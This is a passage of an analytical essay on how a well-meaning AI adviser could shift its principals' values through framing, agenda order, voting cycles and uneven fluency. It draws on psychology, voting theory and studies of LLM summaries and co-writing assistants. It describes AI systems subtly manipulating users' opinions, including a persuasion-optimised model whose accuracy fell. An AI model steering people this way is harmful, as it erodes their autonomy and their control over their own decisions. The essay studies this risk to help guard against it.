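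Order of presentation also mattered in the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, called Switch, the only way to save them is to divert the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, called Push, the only way is to shove a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar scored 3.2 on average when people read Switch first, and 4.2 when they read it after one of the harsher cases. The share of people who rated Switch and Push the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did.

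Philosophers who specialised in ethics did no better. Among 99 of them, 26% rated the paired cases the same when Switch came first, compared with 56% when the harsher case came first. This swing was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. Those who reported stable opinions before the experiment were not detectably better at resisting order effects either.

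These results are strong evidence against relying on the principals' education, or on telling them to think carefully. They are weaker evidence about very long reflection, because even the slower group typically spent less than two minutes on a case, and the three principals could spend years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they still expect a high enough level of expertise to help, though they haven't found it.

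*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) includes 2,400 human judgements on claims that an AI model had reworded, for example to sound more emotional or to appeal to prestige. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims, but had no reliable effect on true ones. This is mildly reassuring, since a well-intentioned adviser tells the truth, but the participants were judging whether claims were true. Even if all three principals believed the figure of 50 million, its wording could still lead them to disagree about how much it should count.

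### What present AI systems do to a text

A language model (an AI system that produces text) has to choose its wording whenever it summarises something, even if nobody has told it to persuade anyone. Summaries therefore give some idea of how framing can shift unintentionally.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the most direct study, compared the sentiment of product reviews and news interviews with that of summaries written by language models from five families. The sentiment changed between positive, neutral and negative in 26.42% of cases. In one example, from an earlier version of the paper, a reviewer praises a tablet at length for its price, apps and looks, complains about its storage, still enjoys it "most of the time", but decides to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept two of the virtues and nearly all of the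 complaints. The review counted as neutral and the summary as negative, although the summary's statements are largely faithful to the review.

To test whether the changes affected readers, the researchers showed 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The university and the paper describe this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

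That figure shouldn't be taken as the effect of an ordinary summary, because the researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, counted such reversals for four models, using 1,000 reviews and 1,000 interviews. A negative review became a positive summary in only 1.4% to 2.2% of cases. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The models were also small or old. The largest open one in the published study was Gemma-3-27B-IT, and the only closed one was GPT-3.5-turbo.

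The direction of the changes matters more for drift than their number. In the news interviews, many summaries moved from neutral to negative, but at least as many moved from negative to neutral, so the shifts partly cancelled out. The shifts in the reviews did not cancel out. One model, Phi-3-mini, turned positive reviews into neutral summaries 21.2% of the time and neutral reviews into positive ones only 1.6% of the time. By contrast, *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that other systems' summaries were more positive than the reviews, especially for poorly rated hotels.

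In *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) suggest how a lean like this can arise. Amazon's AI summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews have too much influence because they resemble one another more than real ones do. Zhai and Ching also report that sellers who manipulated reviews improved their sales rank more than competitors did after the summaries arrived. This evidence comes from a real market, but it can't separate the effect of the summaries' wording from that of other differences between these sellers and honest ones.

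Readers are not good at noticing this influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 278 people, again using Amazon's summaries. Both the summaries and the users' reviews changed people's opinions of products, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the users' reviews, and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. If the same is true of advice about values, asking principals whether the adviser has influenced them will miss some of the influence.

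Better models will probably fix some of this, since a superintelligence would hardly lose track of a mixed verdict on a tablet. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 summarisation models and found that their news summaries often contained framing at higher rates than summaries by people, but the rate varied a lot with how developers had trained the models. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) is even more encouraging. It examined 41,331 summaries by the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's browser, covering articles from 15 outlets across the political spectrum. The summaries were broadly accurate, and had less political bias and less negative emotion than the articles.

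Taking the anger out of summaries is good for most readers of the news, but it is still a consistent change of framing. Suppose an adviser summarises a furious pamphlet written on behalf of people born five centuries from now, keeping every argument but removing the anger. The principals gain if the anger was only noise, but if it was a fair response to a wrong, they lose some of the pamphlet's meaning. Testing the summary for accuracy can't show which has happened.

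The adviser may be sensitive to wording as well. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* tested six models on gain and loss versions of the same choices. Even with extra information, the models' choices under the two wordings rarely came within 10 percentage points of each other, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. A principal who asked such a model about deaths could receive different advice from one who asked about lives saved. This weakness may not last, since the paper also cites a study in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely unaffected by such wording.

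### When people hear the other side

Most of these experiments show each person only one wording. In public life, opponents usually describe the same policy in different terms, and people argue about it. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman gave people problems of the disease type and let some of them also see the opposite wording or discuss the problem in a group. Framing effects shrank a great deal, and often disappeared, when people saw both wordings or talked with others who had seen the opposite one.

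An earlier study by Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), used articles that presented campaign finance as a matter of either free speech or special interests. Conversations between people who had read different articles eliminated the effect of framing, but those between people who had read the same one did not.

This is the best evidence against treating framing as a serious source of drift, and it probably applies to many uses of AI. It applies less well to the three principals, because they share one adviser. If all three read the same briefing on the reserve, their discussion resembles the conversations that did not help. Showing them several frames is an obvious safeguard, but somebody has to choose the frames, and a moral question may have more than two.

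Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data suggest a further complication. Every participant in the 2015 experiment went on to a second problem of the disease type with the opposite wording, and their regression results imply that the gap between the wordings almost vanished there. Some participants may have seen that the wording shouldn't matter. Others may just have wanted to be consistent with their first answer, in which case someone who gambled after reading about deaths would gamble again after reading about people saved. The average would then look free of framing even though the first wording was still affecting individual choices. (It also counts somewhat against Mandel, since the "at least" reading should have kept the gap open.)

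### From an answer to a value

Value drift requires a lasting change in something more general than a single answer, and none of these findings shows one. Tversky and Kahneman measured one answer to one question. The AI studies measured the tone of texts, or opinions about a product and willingness to buy it. A student who chooses the certain programme under one wording but would have gambled under the other may care about human life in the same way in both cases.

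The best evidence that framing can affect general principles comes from the philosophers. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them, after the trolley cases, about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had read Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. A plausible explanation is that they judged the two cases differently and then adopted the principle that justified the difference. If so, the arbitrary order of the cases led them to adopt a principle they could apply to other cases and defend in an argument.

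But the 2015 experiment did not reproduce this. The figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with the harsher case first, a small difference in the opposite direction. The experiment did find an effect on another principle, about whether harming someone face to face is morally different from harming them at a distance. Some participants read Push, and others read a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Among philosophers, 22% of the first group and 32% of the second said that face-to-face harm was morally better. Other academics showed no detectable effect. So practice in finding principles may make people more likely to turn a passing judgement into a general view. That would be worrying for principals who reason well, but the evidence is one result among many comparisons.

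There is less evidence on how long framing effects last. In the campaign finance study, Druckman and Nelson went back to participants about ten days later and found that the effect had faded. Within a single session, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that the wording of a statement changed people's initial beliefs on two topics, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, but had no significant effect on how far they then changed their minds. This means they did not detectably correct for the wording's initial effect.

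So a single framed briefing probably has little lasting effect on most people's values. The effect could last longer if the principals keep hearing the same frame because the adviser habitually uses it. It could also last longer if they act on the briefing by putting the energy in the reserve, and afterwards explain the choice to themselves and others by a principle about what the living owe to later generations. None of the experiments described here tracked people through either process. If the choice can't be undone, even a shift in values that fades after ten days lasts long enough to determine what happens to the resource.

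## Agenda setting: which options are considered, and in what order

Both briefings on the reserve for later generations assumed that the principals were already considering it. An adviser also affects what they consider. Agenda setting combines three powers: determining which questions a group considers, which options it considers, and in what order.

The three principals asked how to use their new energy supply. They didn't ask whether three people should be making that choice, or whether anyone should make it this year, and the adviser can choose whether to raise those questions. The adviser also chooses which answers to list and what the group settles first, for example whether they fix the size of the reserve before or after they agree on how much to spend on people alive today.

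A superintelligent adviser can hardly avoid using all three powers, because it would see far more options than its principals could examine. Splitting the energy between A, B and C in whole percentages alone gives 5,151 options. Spending an hour on each would take someone about two and a half years of full-time work, before considering timing or who would be in charge. Someone has to shorten the list, and the adviser is the obvious candidate. It might sensibly keep the options that most people would support, those that differ most from one another, or those whose results it can predict best, but these standards produce different lists.

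It is worth the principals asking what the adviser left out, but the adviser will also select what to include in its answer. Principals who read a slanted description of the reserve can compare it with other descriptions, but they won't notice that an option is missing if they have never heard of it.

The AI summaries of Amazon reviews that Zhai and Ching studied favour themes that many reviews share. An adviser that collected options in the same way would list what many people had already proposed, and would tend to miss a good idea that appears in one obscure book. This evidence is indirect because it is extrapolated from shopping, and a superintelligence might be better than anyone at finding obscure books. Researchers could test present systems directly by asking them for advice on decisions where a panel of experts had already written down the reasonable options, then counting which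 kinds were missing.

### How the last option can win

Suppose that after some weeks of discussion the three principals have each ranked the options. Call them Ada, Bruno and Cleo, after their favourites.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | A | B | C |
| Bruno | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ada and Cleo prefer A to B, Ada and Bruno prefer B to C, and Bruno and Cleo prefer C to A. A majority holds each of these preferences, so the majority's ranking is inconsistent even though each person's is consistent. Voting theorists call this a cycle.

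Groups often choose among several options by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the next. Suppose that a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If everyone votes sincerely, for whichever of the two options they like better, the option that enters last wins. For example, if the group starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C.

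Suppose the principals ask the adviser to suggest an order. If it goes by urgency, it might put saving lives (A) first, since people are dying now, then research (B), then the reserve (C). The reserve then wins, and the people in most urgent need get nothing. If it goes by ease of explanation, it might start with the lives saved, go on to the reserve, and leave research until the end because its value is uncertain. Research then wins. In both cases the adviser has determined the outcome without preferring it.

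The length of the list matters here too. Suppose the adviser had also offered D, an equal three-way split, and each principal had ranked it second. D would then beat each of A, B and C by two votes to one, making it a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise votes. Lehtinen notes in work on voting theory that when there is a Condorcet winner, the order of these votes makes no difference, provided that people vote sincerely or vote strategically with full information. The order mattered for Ada, Bruno and Cleo only because the adviser had left D off the list.

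### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that cycles are almost unavoidable when a group votes on policies that can vary in two or more ways at once. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) represents each policy as a point in a space with at least two dimensions. Every voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. Unless some point can survive a majority vote against every other, a sequence of votes can lead from any point to any other, with each proposal beating the one before. Someone who sets the agenda, knows everyone's preferences and faces sincere voters can therefore reach any outcome. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to much more general preferences, and notes that the outcome could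 even be one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

Dividing the energy supply is a problem of this kind. It has two dimensions, because the shares for A and B determine the share for C. With three principals, an unbeatable division exists only if one person's ideal lies exactly on the straight line between the other two. Suppose that Ada's ideal split between A, B and C is 60/20/20, Bruno's is 20/60/20 and Cleo's is 20/20/60. Each measures how bad a proposal is by its distance from that ideal, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For Ada, the division 30/30/40 is at a distance of √(30² + 10² + 20²), or about 37. Here is a sequence of three votes that starts from that division:

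| Division (A/B/C) | Distance for Ada | Distance for Bruno | Distance for Cleo | Who votes for it against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30/40 | 37 | 37 | 24 | (starting point) |
| 45/45/10 | 31 | 31 | 61 | Ada and Bruno |
| 65/0/35 | 25 | 76 | 55 | Ada and Cleo |
| 0/20/80 | 85 | 75 | 28 | Bruno and Cleo |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and all three principals end up further from what they want than when they began.

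This example took some searching to find, and an adviser with no particular outcome in mind is unlikely to come across one like it. The last vote depends on Bruno caring about the difference between 76 and 75. The share for A also rises from 30% to 65% and then drops to zero, which the principals would presumably notice. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) discusses several such limits, most of which McKelvey had already recognised. An important one is the parliamentary rule that the last vote must be between the surviving proposal and the status quo. Under this rule, no proposal can pass unless a majority prefers it to the status quo. With 30/30/40 as the status quo, 0/20/80 would lose unanimously.

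Feld and colleagues also measure how much room an agenda setter has, using a circle they call the yolk. It is the smallest circle that touches every line with at most half of the voters' ideal points on each side. For three people whose ideal points form a triangle, the yolk is the circle that fits exactly inside it. The yolk's centre marks the middle of the group's opinion, and its size shows how far the group is from having an unbeatable option. The smaller the yolk, the more steps it takes to lead the group away from the centre, though leading it back is easy. They conclude that realistic agendas will probably end near the middle.

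This is fairly reassuring. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) still list among the field's central lessons that strategic agenda setting can generally steer a group's decisions, but they are writing about self-interested political actors. A well-intentioned adviser has no reason to search for a path to an extreme outcome. The order in which it presents options will probably make little difference if the principals already want similar things. If they want very different things, the range of moderate outcomes is large, and the order can still affect which one they reach.

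### Experiments with committees

The economist Charles Plott and his colleague Michael Levine had a practical reason to study agendas. Their large flying club was going to meet once to decide by majority vote which aircraft it should have. Preliminary discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, and the club voted for the fleet the two men wanted.

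One success of this kind could be luck, so Plott and Levine turned to laboratory committees, which eliminated options through a series of votes. Each participant's pay depended on which option the committee chose, so the experimenters knew each person's preferences. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine concluded that within a range of circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They didn't know the boundaries of that range, or exactly how the influence worked.

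Agendas may have less influence when people can talk freely. According to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the laboratory experiments left little doubt that agendas can have a major effect, but this was clear only when committee members could hardly talk to each other. The three principals can talk as much as they like, so the laboratory results may overstate the risk to them.

Talking can also have the opposite effect, favouring proposals that come early. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote yes or no on a series of separate proposals that members knew in advance. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, even when a chair set the order to suit herself. Putting the most urgent matter first may therefore help it in a series of separate votes but make it lose in a knockout contest like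 the one between A, B and C. An adviser could reasonably do this in both settings without noticing that the effect had reversed.

### What the principals can do about it

Intelligent principals would realise they could look ahead and vote strategically. Suppose that they vote on A against B and then put the winner against C. If A survives the first vote, it will lose to C, but if B survives, it will beat C. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B. Ada, who likes C least, votes for B although she prefers A, and B wins. The last option no longer wins, but the order still determines the result. C wins if A enters last, and A wins if B enters last.

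Theorists used to think that strategic voting considerably reduces an agenda setter's power. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* traces that conclusion to an assumption that every agenda has the form used here, where the winner of each vote is put to a vote against the next option. Real committees and legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other kinds of agenda, which restore some of the setter's power.

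Another approach is to have the group vote on one dimension at a time, a procedure Shepsle (1979) examined in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. Suppose that Ada, Bruno and Cleo, with the ideal splits given above, first settle the share for A. Ada wants 60% and the other two want 20%, so 20% wins. They then divide the remaining 80%. Bruno wants more for B, Cleo wants more for C, and Ada wants them to be equal, so B and C get 40% each. There is no cycle, and no agenda could now lead them to 0/20/80. But by the same reasoning, starting with B gives 40/20/40 and starting with C gives 40/40/20, so whichever use the adviser puts first gets the smallest share.

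The right to reopen a vote doesn't help much in a true cycle. If C wins, Ada and Bruno can call another vote and replace it with B. Ada and Cleo can then replace B with A, and Bruno and Cleo can bring back C. This continues until someone stops the voting, and that person picks the winner. Reopening helps more with a path like the one in the table of distances, since a single vote would restore the starting point. The right to add an option may help more than reopening in either case, because any of the three could propose the equal split that the adviser left out.

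It's also unclear how often groups have cycles. If each principal were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of A, B and C, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce cycles, or 1 in 18. Real opinions aren't random, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The political scientist William Riker thought cycles were enough of a problem to cast doubt on the idea of a popular will, and Gerry Mackie replied that real examples are rare. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and finds no good theoretical reasons or solid evidence to support the hope that deliberation removes the problem.

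### Reasons first or decision first

The adviser's choice of question can determine the outcome even when there are only two options and cycles are impossible. Suppose the principals agree to build the reserve if and only if they accept both that later generations will run short of energy without it and that people alive today have a duty to prevent this.

| | Will there be a shortage? | Is there a duty? | Build the reserve? |
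|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | No | No |
| Bruno | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group rejects the reserve if the adviser asks directly for a decision, but builds it if the adviser first asks about the two reasons and lets the answers settle the decision. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition.

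List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure solves this problem in general. Any procedure that accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally and treats every proposition in the same way will sometimes give the group inconsistent judgements.

An adviser that prefers to start with reasons won't always push a group in the same direction. Starting with reasons makes approval more likely when every reason is necessary, as with the reserve. When any one reason would be sufficient, it can make approval less likely, because a majority may reject each reason even though most members accept at least one. The two effects might partly cancel out over many decisions, but they can't in a single large decision like this one.

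### The order of questions for one person

So far the order has changed what the group does, while its members have kept their values. But order can also affect which principles a single person ends up accepting. Suppose that Ada is inclined to agree with each of these statements when she considers it by itself:

- A life counts equally whenever the person happens to live.
- If lives count equally in this way, the reserve should come first, because later generations are so numerous.
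- The reserve should not come first while the group could save 50 million people alive today.

Ada can't consistently hold all three. If the adviser takes them in this order and she sticks to what she has already accepted, she will give up the third. If it starts with the 50 million and then asks about equality, she will have to reject the second and conclude that numbers don't settle the matter. If it starts with the 50 million and then raises the second statement, she will have to deny that lives count equally. Each order uses only valid reasoning from statements she finds plausible, but leads her to a different moral view.

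List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, analysed sequences of this kind. He assumes that people consider statements one at a time and let earlier answers override later inclinations when the two conflict. For a single person, he proves that different orders can produce contradictory conclusions only if her initial inclinations are inconsistent. Groups are more vulnerable, since order can matter for them even when every member is perfectly rational. (In later work on individual choice, Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, explain framing effects in a similar way.)

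A perfectly consistent principal would therefore be safe from this kind of influence. But people who have never had to rank A, B and C are unlikely to have consistent inclinations about them, and resolving the inconsistencies is a large part of what they want the adviser's help with. Ada could also defend herself by revising an earlier answer, which List mentions as an alternative rule. To do this, she has to see that her first answer has no special authority. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, whose judgements depended on which trolley case they read first, often seem not to have managed this.

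List also points out that order dependence gives people a reason to misstate their views. If Ada expects an early answer to bind her later, she may deny something she believes. An adviser learning what she cares about from her answers would then get it wrong.

### From a decision to a value

Suppose the group chose the reserve only because C entered last. Ada, Bruno and Cleo still rank the options as they did before, so their values have not drifted yet. The decision could lead to drift in at least two ways.

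Precedent is one reason the order of decisions can affect their outcome. List gives the example of a government that first commits to low taxes. If it honours that commitment, it will later have to reject spending that it would have approved had it considered the spending first. He suggests that groups follow earlier decisions when the law requires it, when breaking a commitment would damage their credibility, or when reversing course would be too burdensome. List and Pettit add that a group with a declared purpose keeps facing issues to which its earlier recorded judgements are relevant.

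The principals' next such issue might be a powerful new medical technology. They gave the energy to later generations, so someone will ask why they should treat medicine differently. To answer, they need a principle that explains the earlier choice, and the fact that C entered the vote last isn't one. They may decide that new resources belong mainly to people who are not yet born. If A had entered last, they might have adopted a principle that favours the living. Anyone who joined the group later would learn the principle but might never hear about the order of the votes. The principals could avoid this by recording how close the decision was and that the order determined it, though groups probably don't often keep such records.

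People may also come to prefer what they have chosen. In the standard experiment, called the free-choice paradigm, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, report that researchers had found this repeatedly over 50 years, but also point out a serious flaw in the method that Chen and Risen had identified.

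The flaw is that a choice may change a preference, but it also reveals one. First ratings are imprecise, so suppose someone rates two books 5 out of 10 when she really likes one at 6 and the other at 4. She will probably choose the one she likes better. If her second ratings are more accurate, she will give 6 and 4, and the gap between the books will have grown by two points although her preferences never changed. To separate the two explanations, experimenters can compare these participants with others who rate everything twice before they choose. Chen and Risen argued that, because of the flaw, the evidence for a real change was still insufficient. In 2013, Izuma and Murayama complained that researchers were still publishing studies that ignored this criticism. The evidence has since improved, as a 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman of experiments designed to avoid the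 flaw still found an effect.

It is less clear how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, reviews earlier experiments on this. Frey and colleagues found that the change in people's book ratings held steady for the half hour they tested. Walster, who asked people to choose between jobs, found no change immediately, a preference for the rejected job after four minutes, a preference for the chosen one after fifteen, and no change after ninety. Few studies had followed people for weeks or months.

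Applying these results to the principals is a considerable extrapolation. Books and smells are not moral values, and the participants chose for themselves, whereas Ada voted against the reserve and may go on resenting it. The effect is more likely in Bruno, who voted for C because the alternative at that point was A. The experiments suggest he might come to like C somewhat more and A somewhat less, but they give no reason to think he would stop preferring B. Precedent could have a stronger effect, because a written principle can guide the group's next decision even if no member feels differently about the last one.

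## Selective fluency: when the adviser expresses some values better than others

An adviser could list every option, word each fact evenly and take the questions in an order that nobody objects to, and still make a better case for one value than for another. Suppose Ada asks it why option A matters:

> Option A would give 50 million people an average of 30 more years. Four million of them have a child who has not yet started school. Without A, most of those children will lose a parent before they are ten.

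Then Bruno asks why option B matters:

> Option B would add to human knowledge, which many people consider valuable for its own sake.

Both answers are true, but Bruno's is too abstract to picture in the way Ada can picture hers. A good historian of science might have told Bruno what it was like to learn in the 1920s that the Milky Way was only one galaxy among many, and he might have recognised what he cares about in that account.

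Selective fluency means expressing some values and arguments more clearly and convincingly than others of equal merit. It differs from framing, which is a choice between wordings of the same facts, because the adviser may have no better wording for the considerations it expresses poorly.

Drift would start with the adviser explaining some considerations better than others, with more examples and readier answers to objections. The principals find these considerations easier to follow and take that as a sign that they are true or important. They ask more about them, partly because they now know enough to ask good questions, and the adviser again answers well. After some months, Ada, Bruno and Cleo discuss the energy supply in terms of lives and years even when the adviser isn't there. Bruno still feels that knowledge matters, but he can argue for it only by counting the lives that discoveries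 save, which isn't why he cared about it.

### Where the unevenness comes from

Present language models learn mostly from text, and people have written far more about some values than others. Public health and economics have shelves of textbooks that weigh lives against costs, with the standard objections and replies. A sense of duty to a river or to one's ancestors may be just as serious, but people have often passed it on through speech and ritual. A system that learned from libraries will probably have more to say about the textbook values. (A superintelligence might depend less on what others have written, so this source of unevenness could shrink.)

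Some values also have units of measurement. An adviser can tell Ada how many lives A would save, what each would cost, and how the answer changes if the estimate is 20% too high, but there is no comparable way to measure the worth of knowing how the universe began.

Another source of selective fluency is the difference in feedback between fields, which Christiano raised with Dai in the comments under Armstrong's post. An AI system can improve quickly at a task if it gets prompt feedback on whether it succeeded. Christiano gave two examples of the resulting imbalance. AI may give people destructive technologies without making them better at coordinating, and it may help them build new AI systems that existing safety techniques don't cover, without speeding up work on those techniques.

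An adviser can tell within minutes whether it has changed a listener's mind, but not whether she was right to change it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts which reply will shift someone's opinion most. When two openly available language models used it to choose their replies, they became 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points. Nobody could build a similar dataset labelled by whether each person should have been persuaded, because there is no agreed way to decide that.

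For the three options, the sources might combine roughly as follows. These are guesses, and a real adviser's strengths could be different.

| | What people have written | What the adviser can count | When anyone learns whether the advice was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people alive today | A vast literature on medicine, welfare and economics | Lives, years and costs | Within years |
| B: exploration and knowledge | Histories and memoirs, with little agreement on how to weigh them | Projects and discoveries, but not the worth of knowing something | After decades, if ever |
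| C: a reserve for later generations | A small, technical literature | Expected shortages and numbers of people | After centuries |

A won't necessarily gain the most from the adviser's uneven fluency. The case for C can be easy to remember because it fits in one line of arithmetic and ends in a huge number, since a very large number of future people multiplied by even a small benefit gives an enormous total. B seems likely to gain the least, because people who care about exploration often care about the part that can't be quantified.

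### Does what is easy to understand seem true?

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information. The best-established finding concerns repetition, which makes a statement easier to process. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported that people rated plausible trivia as more likely to be true if they had seen it before. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), a medium effect by convention. Ratings of the same statement rose somewhat less from one reading to the next (d = 0.39).

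The effect weakens with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) followed people for a month and found that the advantage of repeated statements fell from about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale to 0.14.

Repetition makes a statement familiar as well as easy to process, so other experiments changed only how easy it was to process. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed readers statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or nearly blended into it, and readers judged the more legible ones true slightly more often. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people thought "Woes unite foes" a more accurate description of human behaviour than "Woes unite enemies". Telling readers to separate what a saying claimed from how it sounded removed most of the rhyme's advantage.

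Several results of this kind have failed to replicate. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) reported that people believe trivia less when they hear it in a foreign accent, but Souza and Markman (2013) found no such effect. Another well-known experiment, with 40 participants, suggested that people solve trick arithmetic questions better when the type is hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty makes them think. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled it with 16 replication attempts and found no effect. So an adviser probably couldn't make its principals more careful by writing its best arguments less clearly.

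There is less work on moral judgement, and some of the results are surprising. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) found that people judged wrongdoing less harshly when the description was unexpectedly easy to read. If that result is sound, an easy-to-read account of an injustice might make it seem less serious.

The evidence supports a modest effect of repetition and smaller, less certain effects of legibility. An adviser's fluency also includes good examples and a clear order of argument, which trivia experiments can't test. Trusting ease may also be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach argued in 2010 that it is a sensible rule for anyone who hears more true statements than false ones, as people with an honest adviser do. But Ada and Bruno already believe everything the adviser told them about A and B. They need to decide how much each should count, and the ease of an explanation is a much worse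 guide to that.

### Nguyen on clarity and captured values

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that because nobody can investigate a question forever, people need a signal that they have done enough, and they often rely on a feeling of clarity. When things fit together and explanations come easily, they stop looking. This usually works, but some systems of thought produce the feeling without the understanding. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain almost everything with little effort, and the scores that bureaucracies use to compare things at a glance. He compares the appeal of such systems to that of sugary food, which satisfies an appetite without providing the nourishment the appetite is for.

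Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, typically a number, and the simplified version takes over her practical reasoning. For example, she buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy and enjoy being outdoors, and a year later she is pacing the kitchen at midnight to reach her target. Nguyen thinks crisp values have a competitive advantage, both in private thought and in justifying oneself to others. He is most troubled that she stops adjusting her aims to her own experience. Most such measures also come from large institutions, which need figures that mean the same thing everywhere, so the measures leave out what is particular to her.

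Suppose the three principals ask for a way to compare A, B and C, and the adviser suggests years of good life. This measure suits A, works for C, and covers the part of B that consists of useful discoveries. It is probably the clearest answer to their question. At their meetings, anyone who argues in these terms can give figures that the others can check, while Bruno can only say that knowledge matters for more than the years of good life it adds. He loses the argument every time, although nobody lies or prevents him from making it, and he may eventually stop believing it himself.

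Nguyen's argument only partly applies to the adviser, which has no institutional need for uniform figures and could find words that fit Bruno far better than any he has found himself. A superintelligence that did this equally well for every value would protect people from capture. The problem arises if it can do this for only some of their values.

A critic could also ask whether people's earlier values were any better. The woman with the step counter may be fitter and glad of it. Bruno's feeling about exploration may have been a vague leftover from childhood. If so, his failure to explain it is some evidence that there was little to explain. Nguyen accepts that simple shared measures are useful, and three people who must decide together have an obvious use for one. Nguyen's complaint seems to hold only in part against this criticism. It applies to someone who can no longer revise a measure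 when it conflicts with her experience, whether or not her earlier values were better.

His warning about clarity is harder to put into practice. He recommends being somewhat suspicious of ideas that feel too satisfying, as one might be of food that tastes too good. But a superintelligence's correct explanations will feel satisfying too, and principals who distrusted every clear answer would favour whatever it explained badly. Both articles rest on examples and argument, so they can't show how common the process is.

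### Writing with a one-sided assistant

Experiments with AI writing assistants come closer to measuring it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

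That study used a model of the GPT-3 generation. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed it with two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing, and could accept them with a key press. On a five-point scale, this group's final opinions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the unaided group's, or close to an eighth of the distance from one end of the scale to the other.

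A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. The list had less effect than the suggestions did, so the shift wasn't only a response to new information. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested text.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The people who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant moved towards its side, and the control group did not move. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

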